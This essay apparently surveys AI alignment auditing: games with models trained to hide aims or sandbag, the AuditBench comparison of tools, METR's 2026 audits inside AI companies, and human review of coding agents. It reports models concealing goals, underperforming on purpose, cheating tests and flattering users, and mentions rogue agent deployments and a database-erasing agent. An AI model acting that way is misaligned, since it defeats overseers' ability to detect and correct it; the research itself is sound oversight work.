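Asking the model about its aim was of little use because it had learned to conceal it. But a chat model is a text predictor, so an auditor can have it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had been trained to conceal its aim only in the assistant's replies, and Marks said that the simulated user would sometimes reveal it outright.

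Auditors can also describe, in the third person, an assistant that keeps putting chocolate in recipes, and have the model complete a sentence about why it does this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the original experiment, the simulated user revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the completed sentences did so in 11.4%. These rates are low, but samples take little compute to generate. At 11.4%, twenty samples have about a 91% chance of containing at least one such answer, though the auditor still has to recognize it among the wrong ones.

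### Examining internal activity

As a model processes each token, its state at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually means little, because many concepts overlap in it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large stock:

activity ≈ a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + …

For any token, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is active, and auditors can then look for active features that have no obvious connection to the current conversation. In the experiment, according to VentureBeat, some features related to the hidden aim were active even when the question was innocuous.

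In the Llama copy, for example, one feature was active when the model put a country's population in parentheses, wrote needless decimals, recommended movies or urged people to vote. These habits look unrelated, so a shared feature suggests a shared cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers did not know whether it would have led an auditor to the model's aim.

### What four teams can prove

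The result fits an argument Casper and colleagues had made a year earlier, that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They pointed out that a language model's explanation of its own decision often does not match how it reached the decision, which limits what an auditor can learn by asking. They also warned that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it creates unfounded trust. If the fourth team had been the only auditor, it would have reported no hidden aim, and readers might have concluded that the model had none.

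The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of access, though. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also consisted of different people, so skill may explain part of the result. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. It might have needed neither, because both of the indirect ways of questioning the model use only inputs and outputs. They do require control over the raw text that the model continues, which many commercial services don't allow.

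This single case proves only that auditors with deep access can find a hidden aim of this kind and that a team of researchers with black-box access can miss it.

### Security objections and the replies

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk as an advantage of black-box audits. The copy-proof interface that Casper and colleagues propose must do more than keep the weights off the auditor's computer, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some other internal quantities. A small sample of the weights, however, would probably be harmless. Their paper therefore suggests letting a developer contest a particular request and having someone rule on it. Another option is to give auditors unrestricted access to a mock model and mock data, which they use to write tests that are then run on the real system.

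Auditors can work more freely in a secure room on the company's premises, but the company may have less control over them than over its own staff. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another and researchers who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them. They also point to American financial auditing, where the law restricts conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards.

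They suspect that companies are reluctant to give auditors more access for reasons beyond security. A thorough audit might expose disappointing performance or careless risk management, and lead to legal liability. Having auditors work in a secure room would not remove those concerns. They conclude that without legal requirements, developers would have strong incentives to limit access.

### A harder game in Britain

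Anthropic's game could not measure false alarms because its only model had the problem the auditors were looking for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a game that included models without the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they performed worse on some tests than they could have. Three or four auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. At the end of each phase, they stated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

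| Model | Sandbagging? | After 160 hours | After 80 more, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

A judgment counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for one that was not. They judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would be expected to get two or three right. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

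Being allowed to train the models helped the auditors most with Cedar, whose scores jumped after training on a single correct example. But they ran out of time before they could train Yew at all, or Oak on the hacking exercises where it was underperforming. According to Taylor and colleagues' later analysis, that training would probably have corrected both verdicts.

The auditors' skill, or at least their confidence in the tools, also mattered. In the first phase, measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also produced false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to use them. The auditors therefore did badly despite having far more than black-box access. However, one team's results can't give reliable detection rates, and this team's opponents had built the models to fool it.

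### Agents as auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh. Researchers can therefore run the same audit repeatedly and measure how often the agent succeeds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that chatted with the model from Marks's experiment, searched its training data and examined its internal activity. The agent found the model's aim in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

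The data search and the interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, were key to winning. This is better evidence for the value of deep access than the fourth team's failure, because it comes from many attempts. It is still imperfect because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to read the suspicious transcripts it collected. A separate agent wrote tests for behaviors researchers specified, and 88% of its runs distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

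### AuditBench

The 13% and 42% figures both come from one model with one aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to compare tools more widely. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behavior in through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and gave each version either weaker or stronger training in concealment.

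The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

Several tools were variations on the questioning methods from the first experiment. In text completion, the model continues a text outside any conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The agent could use these tools by itself or with the help of a second AI model, which generated many varied inputs and returned all the results.

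| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user's messages or prefilling, without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User's messages with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

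White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with weaker concealment. On models with stronger concealment, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. How the researchers had trained a model affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

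These results conflict less with Casper and colleagues than they seem to. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been so useful in the earlier game. The agent also often had the right evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the model's planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it, which explains why the helper made such a difference. The tool that encouraged honesty did harm because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

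Finding some behaviors depended on having the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Chat rarely revealed this and no white-box tool helped, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment. For a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs that found the bias from 1 in 16 to 8, and two of the tools with a helper raised it to 15.

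### Planted aims and aims that arise by themselves

The success rates above don't measure the chance of catching an aim that arose by accident. They don't even carry over reliably from one planted aim to another. The two indirect ways of questioning Marks's model had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the copy that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made.

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of training, which leaves a compact trace in the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses that trace to isolate planted behaviors, comparing a model's weights before and after the training. An aim that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why planted behaviors might instead be harder to find.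 They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it, whereas a model that decided to underperform might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. Researchers don't have enough natural examples to settle which kind is easier to find.

Auditors have found some behaviors that no one planted. One of Anthropic's agents helped uncover several in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss." But no one has a complete list of a real model's behaviors, so these findings don't show how much the audit missed.

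Models that don't try to hide are easier to audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves.

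An audit may also be unrepresentative if its conversations look artificial enough for the model to recognize the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. Their measure of how well its conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. This improvement is a practical reason to give auditors access to deployment details as well as weights, although the rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly.

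Marks hopes that developers will eventually be able to give a model to the best auditors and be somewhat reassured if they find no hidden aim. How reassuring that result is depends on how often the auditors find hidden aims that exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 87% of hidden aims, about the rate for text completion with a helper on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If they catch 22%, the average for the hardest models, it lowers the chance only to about 8%.

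## METR's audits inside AI companies in 2026

In the auditing games, the organizers knew the right answer because they had planted the hidden behavior. An auditor inside a real AI company has no known answer to check findings against, and the company's own staff may disagree about what the answer is. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out two audits inside AI companies in 2026. Early in the year, it examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. From August to October, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The companies showed METR evidence that outsiders rarely see, but they controlled how much of it METR could publish.

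### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Much of its work is testing what new models can do without human help. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It had earlier received support through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists for large projects.

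METR accepts no payment for evaluating AI companies, but it takes free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. In September 2026 it named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an Accenture evaluator who reports something embarrassing will be criticizing both a client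 and a major business partner. METR receives no fee, but it can still lose its access.

METR has been wary of the word "audit" and has previously said it did not mean to claim that it was providing oversight or accountability. Its work in 2026 still fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since METR tested companies' claims against evidence and reported its conclusions.

### The pilot at four companies

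Outside evaluators often test a single model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and may have other models it never releases. In November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

The pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains how the pilot worked.

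METR sent the companies a questionnaire about what their models could do, how quickly the models were improving, and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. Each company also let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Commercial products often show users only a summary of this reasoning, and the summary may leave out the part where the model considers cheating.

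METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft and told them it was not asking for their approval. It made only minor edits in response. In some earlier projects, companies could review and approve METR's reports, so METR was more independent this time.

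However, the companies could redact or anonymize any nonpublic information about themselves, and could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving nonpublic information for the report.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop.

### What the terms cost

METR admits that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. For example, companies could leave silently. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and dropped out, readers would have seen the same four names. Companies with bad results have more reason to leave, so a report produced on these terms may make the industry look safer than it is. METR offered this option to maintain good relations with the companies, some of which might not have joined without it.

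Readers also saw little of the redaction process. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged, subjectively by its own account, that the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies removed several interesting supporting details without readers being told. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. One commenter on the summary thought METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. That seems fair for a voluntary scheme, and METR deserves credit for disclosing most of the evidence that supports the comment.

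Ajeya Cotra, who ran the pilot for METR, described other drawbacks in a Planned Obsolescence blog post supporting Total Research Transparency, a proposal to make nearly all AI research public. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it hoped to publish was closely connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It therefore had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence, then write questions whose relevance a company would immediately recognize.

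This worked for dangers that METR already had in mind. For example, it could ask whether any model had a design that let it reason in "neuralese," internal numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. All four companies said no. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked. By contrast, the successful teams in Anthropic's audit experiment could search a model's training data without first explaining what they expected to find, and they probably couldn't have predicted something like chocolate in recipes.

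METR's contacts also sent the answers up the management chain, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response." This review may well prevent errors, but it removes doubts and half-formed suspicions that an engineer might mention in conversation.

For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. After the companies finished their redactions, the group could talk to more people, who raised many considerations it had missed. By then the companies had settled what METR could disclose.

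Some of this secrecy comes from METR itself. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it handles. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are understandable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

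In the same months, a separate project proposed by an Anthropic employee gave METR a closer look at that company. A METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and found several new vulnerabilities. Because the tester could attack the systems directly, they didn't have to rely on Anthropic to say where the weaknesses were. But the secrecy was even stricter than in the pilot. Nobody else at METR could know how the work was going, and according to Cotra, the tester had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with a manager for three weeks.

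### A risk report that METR found unconvincing

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed parts of several. The most critical review, published in May 2026, covered a section of Anthropic's February report that dealt with the danger that AI could automate research, including AI research. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe in this way.

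METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for AI greatly accelerating AI research before fully automating it. A company could show that no model can replace its researchers and still be developing new models much faster than before.

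Readers of the February report could have spotted the weak argument, but they couldn't have examined the survey. METR notes that Anthropic also relied on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private. METR published an original and an updated version of its review, and recommends the original because it covers the report as METR first received it.

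Anthropic addressed acceleration much more directly in its next risk report, in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had significantly sped up its research and Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software. It also gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. The models had improved since February, so Anthropic might have changed its account even without METR's criticism.

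In November, METR published its review of the new section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

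### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR audited Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

According to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR measurements from the main stages of training, the amount of compute it used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. It also told METR when each model had become available to most employees. An outsider who knows only the release dates can't tell how long a model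 has been helping to develop its successor.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models itself, so in this respect it saw less than in the pilot.

On October 15, during the audit, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." It had promised such access in September and had signed a White House accord with a similar pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that their access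 to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and the design of its models. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic redacted and whether METR considers the redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

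Different terms evidently applied to the report on Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information in it.

| | Pilot, four companies | Research audit, Anthropic | Embedded team, terms of October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could METR test unreleased models? | Yes, and read the raw chain of thought | No, and it did not ask to | Access to internal tools, roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams |
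| What could the company redact? | Any nonpublic information about itself | Any nonpublic information | Only categories fixed in advance |
| What did readers learn, or what could METR tell them, about redactions? | METR noted those it judged highly relevant | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | METR may also tell them whether it thinks a redaction justified |

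As written, the October terms are better for readers. However, "the design of its models" could cover a lot of the evidence about why those models are improving, so readers won't know how narrow the categories are in practice until another report comes out.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers "well-specified tasks," which have a clear goal and a gradable result. AP (2026) omitted this qualification when it wrote, in a one-sentence summary, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

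The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
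| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The results also depend on assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

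METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably been important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

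In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five for the researcher to prepare it and five to run on the chips. If AI makes the researcher 12 times faster, the preparation takes less than half a day but the run still takes five days, so the whole experiment takes about 5.4 days and the researcher finishes experiments about 1.8 times as fast.

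Outsiders could have calculated part of this from public benchmark results, but METR's audit also gave the public new evidence from unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

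### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had read the private version, and Brinsa describes what METR found when it compared the two.

In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought it was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought that describing this as about 2 would have informed readers better than describing it as less than 2.

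Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with the indicator, because 1.97 is less than 2. But research that once took a year would take 185 days at 1.97 times the speed and 182.5 days at twice the speed, and no one can measure the pace of research well enough to detect that difference. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true at 1.3 times the speed, when the same research would take 281 days, so a reader of the public report couldn't tell which Anthropic meant.

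Anthropic's wording is partly defensible. The company believed the true figure was probably below its estimate, and METR's October results don't clearly contradict the wording. If the overall pace had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. But Anthropic knew in August that it might already have passed a factor of 2, and it left that out of the sentence most readers would remember.

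Outside readers could not have found this problem from the public report alone, and exposing it took someone who had both versions and the right to mention the difference. Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 and evidently chose not to. That is to its credit, but it also suggests that the number was not too sensitive to publish, at least by November.

### Most of the best evidence stayed private

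METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Together with notes elsewhere in the report, the table covers every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. Describing the redactions was difficult because a clear description of some of the missing evidence would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. The table is an improvement on the pilot, in which METR told readers about redactions only when it considered them highly relevant.

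*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding may matter more for policy than the estimate of the current pace, since a government that expects the acceleration to level off has less reason to hurry. But Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can dispute the finding only in general terms, whereas they can argue with METR about how to fit a line through the AECI scores.

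METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if METR had counted something simple, because other experts who saw the evidence might interpret it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

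Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reported by AP and quoted by Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because people who worry about AI speeding up its own development should not want every company to learn how Anthropic did it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how many the company would have made for safety reasons alone.

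*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a more general version of this defense. In it, Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. In November the public received METR's conclusions but less than half of the evidence that had most influenced them.

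Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questioned this approach about six weeks before METR's report came out. Readers can rely on a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing every invoice because the auditor applies widely accepted accounting rules. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore argues that it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying, and that the evidence should be public so that researchers can work out the standards. The November report supports this argument fairly well, because METR's staff disagreed among themselves about the acceleration after eleven weeks with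 the data, and nobody else could examine most of what they disagreed about.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could see the full report without making it available to other AI companies.

### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw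 under the same rules.

METR's 2026 publications are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it audits. METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, highlighted the 1.97 figure, and thought an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, though Anthropic had reported this differently and in softer terms. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left these out. But readers can't see which points METR decided not to press, and it has admitted holding back some unflattering claims in the pilot.

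Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their report, while Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes independence, in particular holding no equity in the company. METR is closer to meeting this requirement than Accenture is, but nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the list.

Having another evaluator repeat METR's work would also reduce reliance on METR. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. If two evaluators saw the same private data and made separate estimates, readers would have a much better idea of how much the result depended on METR's judgment.

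### What employees can tell an evaluator

An evaluator inside a company gets much of its information from employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. METR's account of research at Anthropic, for example, relies partly on its interviews, of which there were about fifteen.

If a company fired a researcher over messages to an evaluator, it might say the researcher had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researcher might answer that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

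Both sides could be partly right, because an employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about which documents to share or which channel to use. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and the investigation's findings to judge whether that happened.

Even if the company had good grounds, its remaining employees would learn that they can lose their jobs over how they communicate with an evaluator. Those unsure of the rules would probably say less. An evaluator would struggle to detect this, because a cautious employee and one with nothing to report give similar answers. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues should help, but employees could rely more on a written rule that says what they may share and protects anyone who follows it.

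An evaluator that can test a company's systems itself depends less on what employees are willing to say. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

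## People reviewing AI decisions as they happen

To stop an AI agent from deleting a customer database, somebody has to see the action before it takes effect and be able to refuse it. Programmers do this when a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, and military officers do it when targeting software recommends a place to bomb. METR's audits inside AI companies each took weeks or months, which is too slow to stop an action like this.

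*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. An organization that makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates only an illusion of control. One of the paper's examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report about a patient. The radiologist has the scan, knows how to read it and can overrule the software. Many reviewers of AI decisions lack the necessary information, expertise or authority.

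### Permission requests from coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and changes files, runs commands and tests its own work. It normally asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command that could do damage. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests.

Most requests are probably harmless, so even a user who studied every one might approve 93% of them. But a person who has just approved thirty harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic gave this fatigue as a reason for letting a classifier make some of the decisions.

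Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each action and instead intervened when something looked wrong. These figures don't show how often they intervened too late.

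For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Nearly all 17 developers used agents several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some wrote lists of things it must never delete, while others used the default settings. Developers also discussed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. One developer would write the most important lines of code himself when the agent misinterpreted the plan.

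The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning without a specific reason, and those who did look skimmed it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. If they caught a mistake halfway through, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer said it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

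Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how strictly they checked depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found the agent's code slow to review because they hadn't written it. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky when the agent has also written the tests.

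These are self-reports from a small group of experts, most of them at one company, so we can't infer from them how common each habit is. They also date from 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers could skip live monitoring because their agents' tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents now work on much longer tasks, so that explanation applies less well, and watching agents is now more tedious.

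Checking an AI agent's work at the end is usually good enough for code, because a programmer can reject a change before any customer uses it. It fails when the agent can act on a live system. For example, an agent from the company Replit erased production databases, and a later review would not have restored the data.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

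| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have done about equally well in both columns, provided the two sets of images were equally difficult. But the inexperienced group's accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those images right.

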